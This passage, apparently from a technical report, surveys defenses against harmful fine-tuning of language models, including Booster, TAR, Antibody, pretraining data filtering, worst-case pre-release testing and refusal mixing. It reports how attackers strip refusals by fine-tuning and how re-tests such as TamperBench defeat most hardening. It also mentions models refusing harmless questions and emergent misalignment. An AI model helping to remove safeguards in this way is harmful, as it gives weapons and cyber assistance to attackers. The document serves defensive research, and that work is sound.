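The example also shows a danger in setting λ too high. The bracket is small both when w is large and when w is very negative, where the model already gives harmful answers and has little left to learn. Only the alignment loss f rules out the second case, and f has little influence when λ is huge. In the real experiments, attack success after harmful fine-tuning was 5.2% with λ = 20 but 77.2% with λ = 100. Huang and colleagues likewise suspect that too large a λ prevents the model from learning the safety data properly.

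A real training step requires three gradients: one on alignment data, one on harmful data, and one on the same harmful data after the simulated update. Calculating exactly how the simulated update depends on w would take a lot of computation, so the developer treats the update as constant.

The main test again used Llama-2-7B and 1,000 sentiment examples. This time the starting model did refuse harmful requests, and the researchers used 5,000 alignment examples, plus 5,000 harmful examples for the simulation. They ran Vaccine and RepNoise under the same conditions. The first four columns of figures show attack success after fine-tuning on customer data with different proportions of harmful examples.

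| Alignment method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Alignment time | Memory for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 21.9% | 33.7% | 61.7% | 0.54 hours | 49.3 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.3% | 12.1% | 28.3% | 55.2% | 1.06 hours | 50.5 GB |
| RepNoise | 1.2% | 20.7% | 32.1% | 55.5% | 2.69 hours | 72.5 GB |
| Booster | 1.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 25.5% | 1.86 hours | 57.9 GB |

Booster did not reduce accuracy on the customer's task. On clean data, the Booster model scored 92.9%, against 81.5% for a model with ordinary alignment, perhaps because the ordinary model had learned to refuse harmless questions too. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Booster cut attack success from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B.

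The protection weakened in other conditions. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Booster barely lowered attack success, from 40.7% to 36.7%. Increasing the customer's data from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, still 10% harmful, raised attack success with Booster from 8.3% to 50.9%. Reducing the alignment dataset from 5,000 examples to 500 raised it from 8.3% to 26.6%.

### TAR

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) extends the rehearsal to whole attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues designed it for open-weight models. They assume an attacker who has the weights and enough compute for, say, 500 steps of fine-tuning, but not for a significant fraction of pretraining.

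The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for several steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, the developer measures how safe the attacked copy is and updates the original weights so that the next attack will succeed less well. The full objective is

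min over θ of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

θ is the weights before the attack and attack(θ) is the weights after it. E is an average over attacks that the developer draws from a training set of attacks. L_TR is a loss that is low when the attacked model is still safe, measured on the safety data D_TR. L_retain protects ordinary ability on harmless data, D_retain, by combining the usual language-modeling loss with a penalty for moving the model's internal representations away from where they were before this training. The two λs set the balance.

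Tracing exactly how each starting weight affects the result of a long attack would be impractical, so the developer treats the attack as a fixed shift added to θ and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original.

The choice of L_TR mattered. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions, which eventually held the attacker back throughout fine-tuning. This worked better than using the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. With that alternative, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then dropped again, so the model had learned to obstruct only the beginning of an attack. For refusals, they used a loss that favors refusals over harmful answers.

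TAR's developers tested it with up to 26 attacks, many of which they had not used in training, and varied the learning rate, optimizer and batch size. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They report that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and resisted attacks far better than 12 other safeguards that left models with a similar level of general knowledge.

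TAR requires a lot of compute because every outer step contains several simulated attacks, each with several training steps. One experiment ran for 750 outer steps. The published descriptions make it hard to compare TAR's compute use with Booster's.

### Two successors from 2026

*Antibody*, the two-stage defense by Nguyen and colleagues, builds on Booster. In the alignment stage, the developer minimizes

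L_align(θ) + λₜ · L_sharp(θ) + λ_r · L_refusal(θ′)

L_align is the ordinary alignment loss. L_sharp is the harmful loss at θ minus the lowest harmful loss within a small distance of θ, so minimizing it moves the model to a flat region where harmful examples produce only small updates. θ′ denotes the weights after one simulated harmful step, and L_refusal is the loss on generic refusals at θ′. λ_r is a fixed weight. With a constant λₜ, the second term gives the same update as Booster's penalty. Nguyen and colleagues instead recalculate λₜ at every step, and it drops to zero when ordinary alignment already flattens the harmful loss fast enough.

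In the tuning stage, the provider scores each customer example by comparing two probabilities:

r = log [p(customer's answer | request) / p(refusal | request)]

The provider then gives each example in a batch a weight proportional to e^(r/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. If τ = 1 and a batch consists of a harmful example with r = −2 and a harmless one with r = 1, the harmful one gets about 5% of the weight. This method may also give very little weight to legitimate examples the model would probably refuse, such as a security firm's analysis of malware.

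When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, attack success averaged over four customer tasks was 33.6% after ordinary alignment, 19.0% with Booster and 7.0% with Antibody. Antibody again did worst on AlpacaEval, where attack success was 24.2% and the model's task score was about three points lower than with no defense.

A further experiment on math problems measured the effect of each part. The flatness term reduced attack success from 23.9% to 13.0%, the weighting reduced it to 4.4%, and the refusal term reduced it to 1.2%. Much of the improvement over plain hardening therefore depends on controlling the tuning job, which a host can do too. But the experiment did not test the weighting on an ordinary aligned model, so it is unclear how much a host would gain from weighting alone.

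VaccineBooster combines two older methods, Vaccine and Booster, in one training step. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) add Booster's penalty to a safety update computed under Vaccine's disturbances. Each step takes about four passes through the model instead of one. They aligned Llama-2-7B with each method and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool gave VaccineBooster's answers the lowest, and therefore safest, score, at 0.315 against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. But Booster kept the most explicit refusals, at 50% against 20% for VaccineBooster.

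These results are too limited to be the basis for choosing a defense. The test used ten prompts and one run per method, with no undefended model for comparison, and a repeat run of VaccineBooster retained 40% of refusals instead of 20%. Akram and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and call the trade-off an observed pattern. In an earlier, larger test in the Booster paper, adding Vaccine to Booster lowered average attack success only from 45.1% to 41.2% and reduced accuracy by 0.7 points.

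### Tests by other researchers

Each of these methods did well in its inventors' tests but often much worse in other people's. Rosati and colleagues found Vaccine little better than no defense against all but the mildest of their attacks. In the Booster comparison, RepNoise lowered attack success by less than two points when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues found that Vaccine left the model more harmful than ordinary alignment did on three of their four tasks.

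These comparisons may be somewhat unfair, since researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. The set-ups also differ greatly. Rosati and colleagues attacked a finished chat model with purely harmful data, whereas in the Booster experiments a pretrained checkpoint was aligned and then attacked with data containing a minority of harmful examples.

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Qi and others, and by Rosati and others, as evidence that TAR and RepNoise fail against some attacks. They describe these failures as corner cases and argue that research on hardening should continue. Later evidence suggests that the problem is more general. According to a review by Casper and others, which Hossain and colleagues cite in *TamperBench*, papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but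 the best defense lasts only several hundred steps when other people attack it.

*TamperBench* (2026) is the most systematic re-test so far. It includes Booster, TAR and Targeted Vaccine, but not RepNoise or the original Vaccine. For every pairing of a model and an attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of training settings. Hossain and colleagues then kept the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit is sensible because a model that complies with harmful requests is of little use to an attacker if it has lost the knowledge needed to answer them.

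No defense in the suite withstood the full-strength attacks. TAR did slightly better than most, lowering the average harmfulness score after malicious tuning from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it had no effect on the other two models. On the Llama models, Targeted Vaccine and another defense, CTRL, cut MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, from between 0.38 and 0.46, and the models still became harmful. Hossain and colleagues tested the hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's inventors had released. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

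The defenses had run with their default settings, which may have understated how well they could work. Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a version of TAR against their weakened attack, the one that Booster resisted well on Qwen3-8B, and then searched again for the best attack on each tuned defense. Against the weakened attack, the version of TAR also helped, lowering the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration still ended at 0.82 or higher.

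Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that people who hold the weights can also get past such safeguards without fine-tuning.

### Limited and unlimited attackers

The full-strength results apply to an attacker who has downloaded the weights. A customer of a fine-tuning service has much less freedom. Rosati and colleagues define a defense as successful if t*, the smallest number of training steps that makes the model unacceptably harmful, is greater than T, the number of steps the attacker can take. Hardening raises t*. Someone with the weights can respond by raising T, limited only by money and patience, but in a fine-tuning service the provider sets T. In the one-weight example above, bringing harmful loss down to 2.00 took one step before hardening and three steps after. Three steps would be no obstacle to someone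 with a downloaded copy, but the defense would hold in a service that allowed only two.

The provider can also screen the data that customers upload. The defenses work best when the harmful share is small, and Huang, Hu and Liu argue that ordinary screening can more easily catch uploads with a large share. Suppose a customer uploaded 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. At the error rates of the upload filter that the same research group tested in its survey, about 15 harmful and 771 harmless examples would get through, reducing the harmful share from 20% to about 2%. *TamperBench*'s weakened attack used the same 2% share, and hardening sometimes helped a great deal against it. This rough calculation assumes that the customer has not disguised the harmful examples, which a determined customer would try to do.

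Limits on training are hard to set. The weakened attack was limited to 64 steps, but the customer jobs in the Booster experiments each took 2,000 (1,000 examples in batches of 10, repeated 20 times). A provider that stopped every job at 64 steps would lose many honest customers. It could allow longer jobs with smaller updates, but it would then need to test the hardened model at those settings. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster's attack success rose significantly as they increased the number of epochs from 10 to 100, and rose rapidly with the learning rate. A service that lets customers choose the number of epochs therefore needs to cap it. If customers can keep tuning an already tuned model, the limit must apply to the total across jobs.

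Price alone will not prevent a customer from making many attempts. At the $17 to $38 per job that Fraser and colleagues paid, 40 attempts would cost roughly $700 to $1,500. But the customer could not vary settings that the service does not expose, and 40 suspicious uploads from one account should attract attention.

A provider has to weigh this protection against a loss of quality that affects every customer. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 with tuned settings. The undefended model scores about 0.45, so even the smaller loss is substantial. A provider might reasonably prefer a stricter upload filter, which doesn't affect the model's abilities.

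The case for hardening may be stronger when there is no attacker. Hossain and colleagues also tested a released version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with CRL, another defense that works on internal representations. After tuning on harmless data, its average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The two models had about the same MMLU-Pro score before tuning. After malicious tuning, both had a harmfulness score of 0.85.

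## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights and testing what remains

A developer that controls pretraining can leave dangerous material out of the training data instead of hardening the model's refusals.

A model may fail to explain how to make a virus spread more easily because its developer pretrained it on the relevant virology papers and then trained it to refuse, or because the developer removed those papers before pretraining. Users might not notice the difference, but fine-tuning would reveal it. After fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, the model that was trained to refuse will start to comply and give the full answer. The model that lacks the knowledge will also start to comply, but its answer will be vague or wrong because so few examples don't contain the missing virology. An attacker would have to find accurate documents and train the model on enough of them.

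A host receives a model that has already been pretrained, so the host can only try unlearning, which means training the model further to lose particular knowledge. When Anthropic tested one unlearning technique in 2026, a small amount of fine-tuning restored the suppressed knowledge.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of pretraining filters. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with "biothreat proxy knowledge" removed. The term refers to facts about dual-use biology that are fairly harmless in themselves but can stand in for dangerous ones in research.

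The filter has two stages. The first flags any training document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list, which a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. Keyword matching takes little computation, and it cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones, such as an ordinary article that happens to mention pathogens. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

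The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so in pretraining they skipped the rescue stage and discarded every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. They varied the filter only in annealing, a shorter final phase with more specialized text. There, the strong filter again discarded every flagged document (9.36%), while the weak filter used the classifier and discarded 4.96%. They trained all the models on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little text for the filtered models to reach that total.

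It was difficult to measure how little a model knew. The biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers also used, offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. The first dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second had 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives.

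The filtered models scored at about chance on the version that didn't show the answer choices. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering caused no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of it but still scored well below the unfiltered model, and they withstood more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly disabled circuit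 breaking. This matters for a fine-tuning service because most of its customers are not attackers.

Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be scarcer than compute. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous dataset should be harder to assemble, although nobody has measured how much harder or how good the data would need to be.

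Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights helps a fine-tuning service more than a publisher of weights. If the model lacks the knowledge, the customer has to upload it, and the provider can inspect the upload. The provider could overlook ten harmful examples in a large file but would probably notice millions of tokens about dangerous biology.

### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so the two defenses complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

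In 2025 the researchers considered this limit less serious than it sounds, because a person who can search for the information could read it themselves. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind, pointing out that he can code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. A capable assistant can therefore be useful even to someone who already has access to the information. He now describes filtering alone as insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper gave a "too rosy" picture of it. The host of a hosted model can at least monitor prompts and restrict search tools.

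Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that this is because a scientific fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any text. If this is right, a pretraining filter could stop the insurer's model from learning to culture a pathogen but not from becoming willing to write threatening letters. It would also do little about emergent misalignment, for the same reason.

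### Later experiments

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They then pretrained models in pairs, one on filtered documents and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

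Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

Both descriptions are correct, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little measurable knowledge for the filter to remove. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the filter would work on a model with substantial expertise. Chen and colleagues also left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

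Of the six types of classifier they built, a large prompted model was the most accurate on test documents they had generated. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the generated ones. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by the classifier's test score and has to test it by training a model on the filtered text.

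Work from 2026 suggests that developers can do better than deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, since unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful documents. They targeted medical knowledge and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression by alternating ordinary pretraining updates on the filtered text with updates that made medical text less predictable to the model. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

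Anthropic's GRAM puts the unwanted knowledge in a separate module that the developer can remove. In tests on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing the module worked as well as filtering the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to recover. The protection also became relatively harder to bypass as the models grew. A vendor could in principle keep the module for approved users and remove it for everyone else, while an open-weight developer could publish only the model without it. Both would need to plan for this before pretraining.

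Some developers already release filtered models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the biological model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants), and the developers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. Developers of general language models disclose much less. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies avoid such details for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. A host that wants to offer a filtered model may therefore struggle to find out which models are filtered.

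### Can a developer remove only the dangerous part?

A capable model might work out what the filter removed. Commenters replying to O'Brien argued that a model that understands physics and chemistry well could reconstruct dangerous instructions from first principles, and that a developer could prevent this only by damaging the reasoning that makes the model useful. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines' account of how it decided to release its Inkling models, partly answers this objection. It points out that much biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions and reagents worked in an experiment, which a model learns from particular documents rather than by inference. But the company accepts that general reasoning may turn out to be enough.

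The available experiments don't resolve this objection. Filtering became more effective as the models got larger, the opposite of what the objection implies, but even the largest of these models is far too small to reason like a current frontier model. A convincing test would require filtering the pretraining text of a strong reasoning model, removing its refusals, and asking it to solve problems that depend on the missing facts, with search tools turned off.

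The boundary of dangerous knowledge is also unclear. O'Brien and colleagues avoided defining it themselves by adopting WMDP's definition, and their keyword list still discarded about one document in twelve. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed the model's chemistry and biology knowledge, which legitimate scientists would notice. A narrow filter does less damage but may leave enough related material to keep the model useful to an attacker. Choosing the boundary is partly a judgment about whose work matters, and a host has to accept the developer's choice.

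Offensive cyber skill may be harder to separate out than biology knowledge, because finding a security flaw and fixing one require much the same understanding of code. The largest reported attempt is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data while keeping general coding skills, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the company had found the material in its reinforcement-learning tasks and in the text used for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining.

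On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. If the score is a simple success rate, the share of failures doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so general progress more than made up for the removed data. Nobody has independently verified the figures, and they don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost skill.

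However, there is weak evidence that general ability and skill at cyber exploits can be separated to some extent. The Decoder reported that the earlier Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks but far behind leading American models at cyber exploits. One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained it largely on outputs from Anthropic's Claude, which blocks advanced offensive requests, so the training data contained few examples of such work. This explanation depends on an allegation by a US official.

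### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't be sure what dangerous knowledge its model contains can test it before outsiders have a chance to attack it. The developer fine-tunes a private copy to comply with harmful requests, or to become as good as possible at a dangerous task, and measures what the copy can do. An ordinary safety test of the released model mostly measures refusals, which an attacker with the weights would remove first.

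Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make them through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They worked with a nearly finished version of the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving general ability. They then trained it further to excel at biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and separately at hacking competitions.

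Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On four internal biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing. The team did not tune the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison with them probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

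The cyber training achieved very little. All versions of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model already complied with the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or mishandling tools. This supports the objection that cyber skill is hard to filter out, because a developer that fixes those weaknesses will also make the model better at hacking.

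OpenAI also tested one of its data measures. Besides filtering hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, it had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It had not done this halving for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models scored about the same on biology, so the halving had no substantial effect. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document containing the targeted knowledge. Halving a dataset can leave many such documents in place, and the model can still learn from them.

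Thinking Machines, which also runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, took a similar approach with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released on July 15, 2026. It released a smaller version two weeks later. The company fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their weapons knowledge and cyber skills. It reports that the copies remained comparable to existing open-weight models and gave no new help with dangerous tasks. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which examined weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. None found capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what open models already allowed.

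The Inkling assessment is harder to evaluate than OpenAI's. Neither the company's post nor Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for the tuned copies. The published description covers training the model to comply, but not the further training OpenAI did to make its model excel at harm. Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but a well-funded attacker might also teach it something new. The card's account of pretraining states only that filtering may serve "to advance safety or other objectives", so a host can't tell from it whether Inkling lacks any particular dangerous knowledge.

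Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. Marginal risk is reasonable to measure, but it can justify a long series of small increases in risk. If every developer may exceed the best existing open model by two points, ten successive releases could add twenty points without any one of them seeming reckless. Wallace and colleagues recognize this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

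### Why the result can expire

A worst-case test gives only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because someone with better data or methods may make the model dangerous even if the testers could not. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data was small and incomplete, they used simple agent software, and they did not retrain the model on the documents their filter had removed. The last omission is important for a filtered model because restoring the missing text is the obvious attack.

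The bound also gets less informative with time, because attackers can combine old weights with new training methods, better agent software, or data written by a stronger model. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues described the best models as far below expert level at offensive security. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Attackers in 2026 have much better tools and examples than OpenAI's testers did, even though gpt-oss itself is no more capable.

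Developers can repeat the test as techniques improve, but the result is useful only to someone who can still act on it. If an old model fails a new test, a closed-model vendor can restrict fine-tuning or add filters. A publisher of open weights can warn users but can't change the copies they have downloaded. The test requires the weights and a training budget, but not control of pretraining, so a company that hosts open models can test any model it offers and stop offering those that fail.

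## Adding safety data to a customer's tuning run

A company that offers a model for fine-tuning has to make sure the model still refuses harmful requests after each customer's job. The simplest way is to add examples of refusals to the customer's data. The ordinary fine-tuning objective has no term for how the model should answer harmful requests, and these examples add one without changing the training algorithm.

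### Thirty refusals among a thousand examples

Suppose the insurer uploads 1,000 claims letters and the provider adds 30 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The provider shuffles all the examples together and trains the model to minimize

Σᵢ −log p(letter i | request i) + Σⱼ −log p(refusal j | harmful request j)

where i runs over the 1,000 letters and j over the 30 refusals. In each epoch the model processes 1,030 examples, of which 2.9% are refusals. With batches of 10, it receives 103 updates, and about three-quarters of the batches contain no refusal at all. After five epochs it has seen the same 30 refusals five times each.

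So few examples can be enough because training on a refusal has more effect when the model has become less likely to produce it. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the push is 0.01. If training on the letters has lowered p to 0.5, the push is 0.5, which is fifty times as strong. The refusals hardly affect training while the model still refuses, but they correct it when it starts to comply.

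Suppose 100 of the customer's 1,000 examples are harmful requests with harmful answers. In each epoch, the model trains on 100 examples of complying with harmful requests and 30 of refusing them. If no request appears in both sets, the model can fit them all by learning which particular requests to refuse, and the training objective doesn't determine how it will answer a new harmful request.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested almost the same proportion of refusals, 3%. They aligned a Llama-2-7B model themselves, and it gave harmful answers to 3.3% of test requests before tuning. Tuning on dialogue summaries raised this to 29.7%, but with the refusals added, the rate after tuning was only 2.7%. The same addition helped much less when tuning on Alpaca, lowering the rate from 32.3% to 21.7%, perhaps because Alpaca teaches a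 model to follow instructions of every kind. When the customer's data consisted of 100 harmful examples, adding refusals equal to 10% of the data lowered the rate from 64.0% to 44.3%.

### Choosing the refusals

The 3% figure comes from SafeInstr, a set of safety examples that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and trained early LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture. Between 500 and 1,000 examples were enough to make the answers substantially less harmful. But the models were pretrained checkpoints with no safety training, so although the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can create refusals, it does not show whether they can preserve the refusals of an aligned model.

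Bianchi and colleagues took harmful questions from a public Anthropic dataset, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite them as instructions, and had it write safe answers. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. A provider therefore needs examples of refusals of requests in the formats its customers will use.

### Alternating between safety and customer data

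In *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the provider trains the model on safety examples, then on the customer's examples, and repeats the cycle. By default, each cycle has 100 steps on safety data and 900 on customer data.

Alternation alone gave little protection at that ratio. With 5,000 customer examples, 10% of them harmful, the share of harmful answers was 51.6% after ordinary tuning and 48.4% after alternating. It fell to 37.3% when the researchers reversed the ratio, but a provider would then spend most of its computation on safety data. They noticed that the weights moved a long way during each customer phase, and added a penalty on this drift:

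Safety phase: minimize f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_c‖²

Customer phase: minimize h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_s‖²

Here f is the loss on the safety data and h is the loss on the customer's data. The model's weights are w_c at the end of the last customer phase and w_s at the end of the last safety phase. A larger ρ keeps the weights closer to their values at the end of the previous phase.

One test used 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, as in the harmful version of the insurer's upload, but its safety data was not limited to 30 refusals. Ordinary tuning left the model giving harmful answers 44.7% of the time. Mixing in safety data reduced this to 39.7%, and Lisa reduced it to 34.8%. The model was poorly aligned to begin with and gave harmful answers 34% of the time even after training on only refusals, so Lisa prevented nearly all the damage the customer's data would have done. However, accuracy on the customer's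 task fell from 95.1% to 91.3%, though the loss was negligible with 5,000 examples.

A further experiment tested Lisa's drift penalty without the safety data. Harmful answers averaged 32.5%, compared with 39.6% for the full method, but accuracy was 87.0% instead of 94.8% because the model stayed close to its starting point and learned less of the task. A provider without safety data can still protect refusals if its customers will accept lower accuracy.

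### Tying refusals to a secret prefix

A provider can also make the added refusals depend on a string that the customer never sees. It puts the string at the start of the system prompt in every safety example, so the model learns to associate the string with safe answers. The customer's examples don't contain the string, so any harmful ones mostly teach the model to comply when the string is absent. When people later use the model, the provider puts the same string in front of every system prompt.

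The string has to be hard to guess. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), which introduced the method, warns that a customer who guessed an ordinary phrase could design training data to break the association. A provider could limit the damage from a leak by using a new string for each job.

In the tests by Hsiung and colleagues, this method worked better than ordinary mixing and used fewer safety examples. After tuning on Alpaca, the model gave harmful answers 3.7% of the time with 1% prefixed examples and 21.7% of the time with 3% ordinary refusals. After tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 27.3% and 44.3%.

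A provider can do all of this on its own servers. But like PTST's safety prompt, the prefix protects a model only when the provider serves it.

### Penalizing divergence from the base model

Instead of adding refusals, a provider can penalize the tuned model for predicting different text from the base model. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the tuned model's probability for each possible next token and b is the base model's, the divergence is

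KL = Σ q · log(q / b)

Suppose the base model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time. If tuning changes these figures to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04. If it reverses them to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76, about forty times as large. A penalty on divergence therefore discourages reversing a strong tendency far more than it discourages small changes.

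*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested this penalty against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behavior outside that task. The penalty reduced the misalignment by about 95% with almost no training overhead. But it stopped the model from learning the harder levels of a harmless task whose rules departed from the base model's usual interpretation, because it penalizes departures the customer wants as well as harmful ones.

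The same experiments favored interleaving carefully selected safety data with the customer's examples. This also greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and the model could still learn the unusual task. However, it could still learn the narrow bad behavior, so a customer who trained on insecure code would still have a model that writes insecure code.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, try to make the penalty more selective by adjusting it for each batch:

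loss = (1 − β) · customer loss + β · KL

The weight β rises with a risk score between 0 and 1. In one version, a small classifier computes the score from the model's internal state before the model answers. In another, a separate language model judges the answers. If β ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the model trains almost normally on a batch that looks harmless, while training on one that looks dangerous mainly keeps the model from changing.

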